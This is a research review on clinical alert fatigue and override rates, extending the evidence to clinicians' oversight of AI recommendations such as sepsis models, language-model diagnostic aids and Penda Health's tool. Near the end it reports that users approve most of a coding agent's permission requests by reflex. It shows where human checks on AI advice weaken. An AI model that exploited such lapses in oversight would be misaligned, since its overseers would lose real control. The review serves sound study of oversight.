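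Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to fewer alerts over time, a decline that Ancker and colleagues did not find. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks while software alerted them to patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and about 35% at the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each two-week period. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much further, from about 33% to 9%.

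The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive the alerts but did not randomize how long they received them, so something other than repetition could have caused the fall over time. Doctors may have referred most of their willing patients in the early weeks and then kept receiving alerts about people who had said no. That would explain why referrals fell faster than responses. To isolate habituation, researchers could start the alerts 18 weeks later for a random half of the doctors. In week 19, they could compare doctors new to the alerts with those who had already seen them for 18 weeks.

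The New York results do not rule out habituation either. The median clinician there received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one in the same style may have seemed familiar from the first day and never attracted any extra interest. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have received too many alerts for the study to detect further desensitisation. Six reminders is also a very small sample.

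### Whether doctors read alerts at all

Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, object to using the override rate to measure how useful alerts are. Doing so assumes that clinicians read each alert and judge it irrelevant. Baysari and colleagues think this is unlikely when clinicians receive too many alerts. In their view, overriding becomes a habit, triggered by cues in the doctor's surroundings with little conscious intention. A doctor who sees a familiar window would then click the familiar button before thinking about the drug.

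Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for such a habit in the logs of a hospital campus in Singapore. The hospital had introduced an alert for patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time and were at risk of infection. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, in which case it came back the next time. From March 2017 to December 2018, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2%.

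Doctors dismissed 72.5% of alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their 60th. The guideline in the alert window is about 20 words long, and most adults read about four words a second, so the average doctor had time to read it the first time but not the 60th. However, doctors received only 57 alerts each on average, so many never reached a 60th, and the two averages come from partly different groups of doctors.

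To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score *H* that began at zero and changed after every alert:

*H*(new) = *H*(old) + α × (*a* − *H*(old)).

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if she acted on it, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.40 and sixty bring it to 0.95. The researchers compared each doctor with herself at different times and adjusted for factors such as the number of alerts she had received about the patient. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The association held for both interns and senior specialists.

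The score is a weighted record of past dismissals, so the result shows that dismissals tend to follow earlier dismissals. Habit could explain this, but a heart specialist who leaves decisions about the catheter to the patient's surgeon would also dismiss the alert every time, with good reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association and did not establish a cause.

The dismissal rate also understates how much doctors did. They acted on 5,813 alerts, about three for each of the 1,874 patients. The other 60,000 accumulated because dismissed alerts kept returning.

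Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured how long clinicians spent on 1.2 million alerts of 75 types at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts about inpatients and 39% of those about outpatients in under three seconds. They spent longer on alerts about patient safety (a median of 5.2 seconds) than on others (2.6 seconds), so they must have distinguished between them to some extent. But safety alerts were also rarer and more often required a typed answer or a change to the order.

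When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on it during the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. They may have stopped reading it, or they may have learned where to find their usual answer in the menu.

A computer log can't show whether a doctor weighed an alert, because it records when the window closed and not what the doctor took in. Someone who has seen a message fifty times may recognise it in a second. A short look can also be enough to change a decision. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports on an alert for patients with sinusitis, which doctors acknowledged after a median of 7 seconds. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% afterwards. Supportive care for sinusitis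 changed little, so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation.

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 prescribers who answered, 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without looking at the content, and 68% felt they were losing attention to individual alerts. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and those who found alerts annoying may have been more likely to respond. In earlier research by Baysari's group, cited by Wang and colleagues, observers found that senior doctors read 17% of the alerts they received, while junior doctors read 78%.

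In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia in 2024 and 2025. The doctors said they failed to notice some alerts, skimmed others using mental shortcuts, and struggled to understand a few that took too much effort. They worried about missing important information when they overlooked or skimmed an alert, but complained more of frustration and lost time when an alert was hard to understand. Shorter messages would make alerts easier to understand, but they would not help a doctor who never noticed the alert.

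### Eighty alerts in a shift

The median clinician in the New York study received 3.2 reminders and 0.7 drug warnings per visit. At that rate, a primary care doctor who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would receive 78 alerts. If she spent 5 seconds on each, they would take 6.5 minutes. If she spent a minute on each, they would take 78 minutes, about a sixth of her shift.

Weighing an alert could easily take a minute. To judge the warfarin warning properly, she would have to find the patient's last clotting result and consider which other antibiotics would work. In practice, alerts that require an answer can take nearly a minute. At the cancer clinics in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, an alert that screened patients for smoking took an average of 53 seconds per visit to complete and 52 seconds to postpone.

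If four of her 80 alerts are valid and she spends a minute on each alert, she spends 20 minutes for every valid one. If the hospital removed 60 of the irrelevant alerts, that would fall to 5 minutes. She could also glance at all 80 for 5 seconds each and spend a minute on the eight that looked most important. That would take about 15 minutes, but it works only if a glance is enough to get the valid alerts into those eight. Habituation would make this harder, because a valid warning that looks like all the others would not stand out.

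Clinicians at Duke spent far less time than this. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient alerts. Elias and colleagues concluded that time is unlikely to be the cause of alert fatigue, and suggested that interruption is more to blame. However, the logs left out warnings about drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and the recorded times may be short because clinicians did not read the alerts.

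Averages also understate the load on the clinicians who get the most alerts. At Duke, the busiest 5% of clinicians received 41% of the alerts. Each got about 169 a month and spent a total of 13 minutes on them. Spending a minute on each alert would have taken almost three hours. *Special Issue on CDS Failures*, a case report on one highly targeted alert, points out that even a rare alert can be a burden if it interrupts work badly enough.

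### A definition of alert fatigue

Hospitals that want to reduce alert fatigue need a way to tell whether their staff have it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, published this year in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition that researchers could apply. Only one review gave such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

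Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after adjusting for other influences. A response is appropriate if the clinician heeds a warranted alert or overrides an unwarranted one. A hospital using this measure would have reviewers judge a sample of responses soon after it introduced a system and again at intervals. It would also have to adjust for changes that affect attention, such as a winter rush of patients.

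The override rate can't replace this measure, as a hypothetical hospital shows. Its doctors receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid. They heed 60 of the valid ones and override everything else. A year later, either the software produces an additional 1,000 irrelevant alerts, which the doctors correctly override, or the alerts are the same as before and the doctors heed only 30 valid ones. The override rate rises from 94% to 97% in both cases, but the doctors miss more valid alerts only in the second.

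| | Baseline | More irrelevant alerts | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Appropriate responses | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| Valid alerts heeded | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The override rate rises to 97% in both cases, although the doctors have become less attentive in only one of them. The share of appropriate responses rises when the software gets worse and falls when the doctors pay less attention. But it falls by only three points when the doctors miss 30 more valid alerts, and it would still be at least 90% if they overrode every alert. A hospital that adopts the proposal should therefore report responses to valid alerts separately.

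Rates per alert can also mislead when an alert starts appearing more often. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an advisory that appeared about 1.1 times per patient before a redesign and 4.9 times after it. Users clicked the advisory's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, but clicks per appearance fell from about 60% to 14%, which on its own would look like severe fatigue.

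Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue should raise override rates to a similar level for all kinds of alert. In one Boston outpatient study, override rates differed widely by type, and drug interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides overall. Doctors there may have underestimated the danger of interactions rather than grown tired of alerts. If so, the hospital should make the severity clearer, and showing fewer warnings could remove some that patients needed.

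The proposed measure is untested, and it is better at detecting the onset of fatigue than fatigue that is already present. The New York centres had used their software since 2003, so a baseline from 2010 might have recorded clinicians who had already stopped reading the alerts. Their responses could then have stayed steady for years, and the measure would have shown no fatigue. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians as well. But some of the junior doctors they interviewed felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a doctor who ignores every alert may honestly report that alerts don't tire her.

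### Removing low-value alerts

If overload makes clinicians miss valid warnings, removing the worthless ones should help them notice the rest. At a children's hospital whose results Ancker and colleagues summarise, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital switched off irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Removing alerts that pharmacists always overrode could lower the rate this much even if they paid no more attention to the rest. Suppose they had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 of those 930. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, and accept 70, the same number as before.

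Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two types of alert, sparing its doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. One type flagged powerful drugs, and the other warned that a prescription for seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment. Over the next year, prescriptions for powerful drugs gradually became slightly less common, while the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Both changes were statistically significant, although according to the paper's abstract prescribing did not change significantly. The alert about seven drugs may therefore have had a small effect on prescribing, even though doctors ranked it among the most annoying.

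Removing these two types of alert cut thousands of alerts a month, and the researchers saw no harm to patients. But the main reason for removing them was to get doctors to pay more attention to the 33 other types in the survey, and the researchers did not measure whether doctors did so.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made the opposite change when it adopted new software that multiplied its alerts. Clinicians then overrode a larger share of the same haloperidol warnings. A change in the mix of alerts cannot explain that rise, so it is better evidence that irrelevant alerts draw attention away from others. But the new system also presented its warnings differently, so the increase in alerts may not have been the cause.

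Some alerts are worth removing regardless of their effect on clinicians' attention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one that asks hospital doctors to verify a new inpatient's usual drugs, but also appears when an outpatient doctor opens the record. The outpatient doctor is right to dismiss it, however rested or well trained she is.

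Hospitals may nevertheless keep such alerts for years. At the hospital studied in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the information systems department considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information. Its definition did not include acceptance, the effect on clinicians' work, or patients' outcomes. Staff were reluctant to add new alerts because they knew there were already too many, but they changed or retired few of the old ones.

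### Causes and correlations

No study described here firmly establishes that any aspect of workload causes clinicians to miss valid alerts. The best causal evidence concerns false alarms, and most of it comes from outside prescribing. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other settings, including laboratory experiments, in which frequent false alarms made people respond less. False alarms can also worsen performance on the task they interrupt. Doctors probably react similarly, but these experiments cannot show how many warnings doctors would miss on a ward.

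The medical evidence on how simultaneous alerts affect overrides is correlational. Ancker and colleagues describe a review of warfarin warnings in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more relevant than a high override rate because reviewers had judged these overrides to be mistakes. But patients who set off several alerts at once tend to be sicker and harder to treat, which could also lead to mistakes. In their 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues compared hospitals and found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

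A randomised trial sent public health messages to clinicians by email, fax or text. For each extra message per week, the odds that they remembered the content fell by 41%. The trial compared ways of sending messages, not how many were sent, so this link is probably a correlation too, even though the trial was randomised.

The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from a simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, in which hurried clinicians mishandled some alerts by acting automatically. Showing that time pressure caused these errors would require knowing how the same clinicians did without it. Embi and Leonard found falling response rates, and Wang and colleagues found shrinking reading times. Both findings support an effect of repeated exposure, but neither study varied exposure experimentally. In New York, acceptance of alerts had no clear association with the yearly number of patients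 or visits.

A hospital could run the missing experiment with software it already has. It could hide low-value alerts from a random half of its doctors, keep the valid ones for everyone, and have reviewers count how many valid alerts each group heeded. If doctors who see every alert heed 46% of the valid ones, as in Seoul, the hospital would need about 200 valid alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Since only 28 of the 382 alerts in Seoul were relevant, reviewers might have to check about 2,700 alerts to find 200 valid ones. The trial would need to be somewhat larger because one doctor's responses tend to resemble each other.

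## Whether evidence from alerts applies to AI recommendations

Most of what researchers know about how repetition and workload affect overriding comes from studies of alerts. A doctor can override an alert with a click and carry on as planned. When an AI recommendation arrives before the doctor has decided, accepting it is easier, because overriding it means working out another answer and perhaps defending it. A doctor with no attention to spare will therefore tend to override too many alerts and too few recommendations.

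### The easy course

A simple model shows how far apart the two override rates can be. Let *q* be the share of outputs that a doctor examines, and assume that she judges those correctly and takes the easy course with the rest. If a share *v* of alerts is valid and a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, her override rate is

1 − *q* × *v* for alerts, and *q* × *e* for recommendations.

If she examines 30% of all outputs, 10% of the alerts are valid and 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she overrides 97% of the alerts and 1.5% of the recommendations. Yet she is equally careless with both, missing 70% of the valid alerts and 70% of the wrong recommendations. If she examined twice as many outputs, her override rate would fall to 94% for alerts and rise to 3% for recommendations.

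The two kinds of advice typically differ in other ways too:

| | Drug alert | AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | Keep the order, which overrides the alert | Adopt the output |
| Error rate | Often, most alerts are irrelevant | Usually, most outputs are right |
| Effort of overriding | A click or two, sometimes with a reason from a menu | Reaching and recording a different judgement |
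| Visible reasons | A short rule that the doctor can look up | A bare score, a marked image, or a fluent explanation that may itself be wrong |
| Feedback | Harm after an override is rare and may come late | An accepted error may not come to light for months |

A doctor who dismisses every alert is right most of the time, and so is one who accepts every AI recommendation. Neither will often see a patient harmed as a result, so the easy default comes to seem safe to both.

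Even prompt feedback may not correct this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians then saw results that could have shown them that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn from this evidence against the AI. On a real ward, such evidence would arrive more slowly and be harder to interpret.

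The table describes typical cases, but a hospital can reverse the default for either kind of software. An AI score in a side panel that nobody has to open is easier to ignore than to follow. A rule-based alert could trigger a standing order that a nurse has to argue against to stop it. When the advice arrives and what happens if the clinician does nothing may therefore matter more than whether the software uses AI.

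### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The clearest recent test of overreliance on a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models and criticising their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as conventional resources. Half saw the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

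Three physicians who didn't know which group was which graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given sound advice had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

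These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, their leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Consulting the chatbot was also optional. About 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so physicians may never have seen some of the errors.

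The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show how much of the loss came from automation bias. The physicians with sound advice were getting help that the others lacked in half their cases. A physician who recognised and ignored every flawed suggestion could still have scored lower than a colleague who received the right answer.

Most earlier randomised trials of language models as diagnostic aids also used written cases or set tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information and forming ideas. Suggestions might have the most influence at this stage, and the study found a possible sign of overreliance.

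Before language models, the standard example was the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. When the suggestion was wrong, even moderately experienced readers rated only 24.8% of scans correctly, slightly more than inexperienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that language models might make people more credulous, because fluent text can convey more confidence than is warranted, but it reports no study that tested this directly.

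A study published in Nature Medicine in August comes close to such a test. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university, describes the study and its results. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

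This seems to contradict the Pakistani trial, but the physicians there may have lost points partly because they lacked good advice. The tasks also differed. A doctor looking at a rash has evidence of her own, whereas one reading a written case has only the same text as the model.

Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. This is direct evidence that the timing of a suggestion affects how readily clinicians override it. It is also a reason to adjust findings about alerts before applying them to AI recommendations, because an alert about an order always comes after the doctor's first decision.

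### Mistakes that the AI made by itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so experiments that used a system's own mistakes are a useful check. In one such experiment, by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

That figure leaves out decisions in which the physician's first answer was already wrong. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of those. None of the 44 ended with the right answer. The physicians therefore reached the right answer in only about a third of the decisions in which the AI erred. Their first answers were wrong in 29% of all decisions but in 48% of those in which the AI erred, so they were less reliable when the AI needed correcting.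 They also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right, a false override rate of about 10%.

Visible reasons made a large difference. When physicians thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in 8 of 23. Their ratings of the sources may partly reflect the decision, since a physician who had begun to doubt herself may have read the source more generously. The warfarin warning wouldn't mislead anyone in quite this way, because it cites a known interaction and leaves the doctor to decide whether it matters for her patient.

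Clinicians in these studies overrode AI recommendations far less often than clinicians override drug alerts, even when the recommendation conflicted with their own judgment. In the eardrum study by Yi and colleagues, the model's diagnosis differed from the clinician's earlier one 499 times. The clinicians overrode the model in 20.8% of those cases. Professors did so more often (34%) than senior residents (16%) or junior residents (20%). Accepting was usually the right choice, since 95.9% of the accepted recommendations led to a correct diagnosis. Clinicians who override 90% of drug warnings may be responding just as sensibly to software that usually gives them the wrong advice.

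The AI model in a lung pathology trial was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists saw the model's predictions in 5,264 readings, and 120 of those predictions (2.3%) were wrong. In 12 readings, a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its error. In 477, a pathologist who had been wrong without the model was right with it. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may already have been wrong in some of those readings.

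Pathologists seem to have rejected good advice much more often than they adopted bad advice. They were right both with and without the model's advice in 4,327 readings, right only with it in 477, and right only without it in 32. If they were wrong both times in the remaining 428, the model must have been right in at least 308 of those, since it made only 120 errors. When a system is this accurate, mistaken overrides can outnumber harmful acceptances even among clinicians who rarely override. Automation bias is therefore not the only risk with AI recommendations, although it gets most of the attention.

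### Sepsis predictions

Sepsis prediction software falls between the two types. It interrupts clinicians like an alert, but a trained model triggers the interruption. It also warns of a diagnosis they may not have considered, so it doesn't necessarily contradict anything they have done.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020 and flagged 31,591. Researchers later applied sepsis criteria to the records and identified 9,805 patients with sepsis, 82% of whom the system had flagged. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis, a much higher share than in Seoul, where 28 of 382 alerts were relevant.

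Clinicians could open the alert, look at the analysis and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis. They entered a verdict for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They rejected 62% of the alerts they answered, but the rate was only 29% for patients who had sepsis and, as the published counts imply, about 75% for those who did not, so their overrides showed real judgement.

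The results may overstate how well the clinicians judged the alerts. Experts disagree on how to identify sepsis from old records, and a doctor who dismissed an alert may have ordered fewer of the tests that would have revealed sepsis. The clinicians also dismissed 29% of the valid alerts they evaluated. Dismissals were more common when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, which is when a warning would be most useful.

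Workload seems to have affected how clinicians responded, as it does with older alerts. Clinicians were less likely to answer promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss valid alerts in the evening and at night, after adjustment for patients' symptoms. But a high number of admissions was not clearly associated with prompt answers. As with the New York reminders, these findings are correlations, because nobody varied the workload experimentally.

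*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) points out that staff at another large American health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The model's performance score fell from 87% to 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect the clinicians' own suspicion. A clinician who has already ordered a blood culture gains little from a sepsis warning, so ignoring it may be reasonable.

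The gap between 89% and 13% is so wide that an average for "AI alerts" would mean little. Mirugwe attributes much of it to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design TREWS, but acknowledges that the systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received. Acknowledging an alert is also different from entering a verdict. A community hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up based on fixed rules might have allowed a fairer comparison, but *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* relied on interviews with 20 clinicians there, which cannot provide override rates for the two systems.

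Newer systems add a language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) describes two emergency departments that used a model called COMPOSER to predict sepsis four to six hours before it became apparent. From August 2024, a language model also read the clinical notes in uncertain cases. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% after it.

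The researchers took the drop in rejections as a sign that the alerts had become more useful. The alerts may have become more accurate, but rejections would also have dropped if clinicians had simply become more trusting. Telling these apart would require checking which patients had an infection. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly, so there is no sign yet that the higher acceptance led to faster treatment.

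Clinicians' overrides sometimes add little to a model's predictions. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, studied alerts telling hospital doctors that a patient was at high risk of dying. The doctors' agreement or disagreement did not meaningfully improve the predictions. Keeping only the alerts they agreed with worked about as well as raising the alert threshold to a 50% risk, although the doctors identified more of the patients who later died. Agreement still mattered, because patients whose doctors agreed with the alert were much more likely to be referred to palliative care or to have their treatment wishes recorded.

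Hospital policy can also determine which response is easiest. In Adam Hart's emergency department, the protocol turned the sepsis flag into an order for fluids, so he had to argue if he did not want to comply. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimated about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, but that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Evaluating the false alerts takes nurses away from other patients.

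### Red alerts at Penda Health

The best evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, the network of Kenyan clinics where Agweyu and colleagues ran both of their studies. The first version of Penda's AI Consult tool showed comments only when a clinician pressed a button. Agweyu and colleagues found that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Clinicians had already written their notes when the comments appeared, so they overrode the comments by doing nothing.

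In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and checks the record as the clinician works. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which she may choose to read. A red alert opens a window she must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged. The software is AI, but like a drug alert, it flags problems with decisions she has already entered.

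Early tests showed that timing mattered. Penda first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished typing in a field. Penda also found that clinicians might begin to ignore the tool if it showed red too readily, as doctors do with drug alerts.

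Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians who could see the tool with 49 who could not, over 39,849 visits. The software still ran for the second group, but it only logged the alerts it would have shown. The study's main measure of how clinicians responded to alerts was the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one of the final checks was still red.

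At first the tool hardly changed this measure. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, although Penda's reviewers considered the red alerts generally sound. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. The share of visits that started in red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some common mistakes.

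Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found that care improved as well. During the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main period that followed, they made 12.7% fewer. This suggests that many of the early overrides were mistakes. The study does not show which of Penda's changes mattered, because they overlapped. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

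A fall in the number of ignored alerts is not always an improvement. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits whose diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% of those left in green. The red alerts were clearly informative, but the reviewers saw no serious diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red. By the end of the rollout, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have dealt with every real problem, or they may also have changed sound decisions to turn the alert green. The study can't settle this because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.23 for diagnoses).

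The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after the rollout study ended, and offered clinicians no extra incentive to follow the tool. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A hospital could therefore accurately report an override rate of 23% or 80%, depending on whether it counts partly followed advice as accepted or overridden.

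The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts justified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following it in whole or in part. An audit of outright overrides alone would have missed most of the unjustified decisions.

### Which findings carry over

The finding from alerts that best applies to AI recommendations is that people have limited attention. Clinicians answered fewer sepsis alerts promptly after a day with many of them, and Penda had to limit its red alerts so that clinicians would keep reading them. The same problem occurs when people supervise AI outside medicine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its programming agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.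 Most of the requests are probably safe, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

Error rates also matter for AI recommendations, but in the opposite direction. Clinicians who get frequent false alarms learn to dismiss alerts, including valid ones. If a recommendation system is nearly always right, they might stop checking it and miss its rare errors. The evidence for this second effect is weaker. None of the experiments described here compared how carefully the same clinicians check a system that often errs and one that seldom does. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in about one in 44 in the lung trial, but the tasks and the doctors differed too much to compare the results.

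Override rates cannot be interpreted the same way for AI recommendations as for drug alerts. Some researchers proposed a 40% ceiling on overrides of drug alerts. If clinicians overrode 40% of the recommendations from an AI system that is wrong 5% of the time, at least seven in eight overrides would reject correct advice. An override rate of 2% would be very low for drug alerts and would suggest that clinicians found nearly all of them useful. For the same AI system, a 2% rate would mean that clinicians missed at least three in five errors.

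Clinicians cannot catch more wrong recommendations than they override. If *r* is the override rate and *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, they therefore catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors. For alerts, clinicians heed at most (1 − *r*)/*v* of the valid ones, where *v* is the share of alerts that are valid. In Riyadh, clinicians overrode 95.2% of alerts, so if a tenth of all alerts were valid, they heeded at most 48% of the valid ones. A hospital can use these limits to identify oversight that is certainly failing, but only if reviewers have first estimated how often its software is wrong.

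## Which interface features change what clinicians override

Once a hospital knows how often its software is wrong, it can try to get clinicians to override more of the wrong outputs and fewer of the right ones. One way is to redesign the screen, for example by making an alert harder to dismiss, showing it earlier, or adding facts about the patient. Most researchers who tested such changes measured only how often clinicians accepted the software's advice. But a feature that raises acceptance improves control only if it raises acceptance of right outputs more than of wrong ones.

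The difference is large for drug alerts because so few of them need action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified prompt action that the doctor had not already taken. If doctors receive 1,100 such alerts, 100 of them valid, and accept 10% of each kind, they accept 10 valid alerts and 100 needless ones. A redesign that raises acceptance of both kinds to 30% adds 20 valid alerts and 200 needless ones to those they accept. A redesign that raises acceptance of valid alerts alone to 60% adds 50 valid alerts and no needless ones, but overall acceptance rises only to about 15%, so a hospital that compared overall acceptance rates would choose the first redesign even though the second is better.

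### Tiering

Tiering means showing alerts differently by severity, so that only the more serious ones interrupt the doctor. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes a tiered system at Partners HealthCare, the Boston network. For a few very dangerous pairs, such as sildenafil with nitrates, the doctor had to agree to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For a middle group, which included warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a window interrupted the doctor, who could keep both drugs by giving a reason. Other warnings appeared as text on the prescribing screen without interrupting. These made up 77% of the 16,603 interaction alerts at 31 primary care practices in a year.

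Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one tiered its alerts by severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. For moderately severe warnings, the acceptance rates were 29% and 10%, respectively.

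The software did not let the doctors refuse, so the 100% figure doesn't measure their judgement. The moderate warnings are a fairer test. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting the results, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study measured whether doctors complied with the warnings, not whether the warnings were valid. If only one moderate warning in eleven needed action, at least two-thirds of the ones doctors accepted at the tiered hospital were unnecessary.

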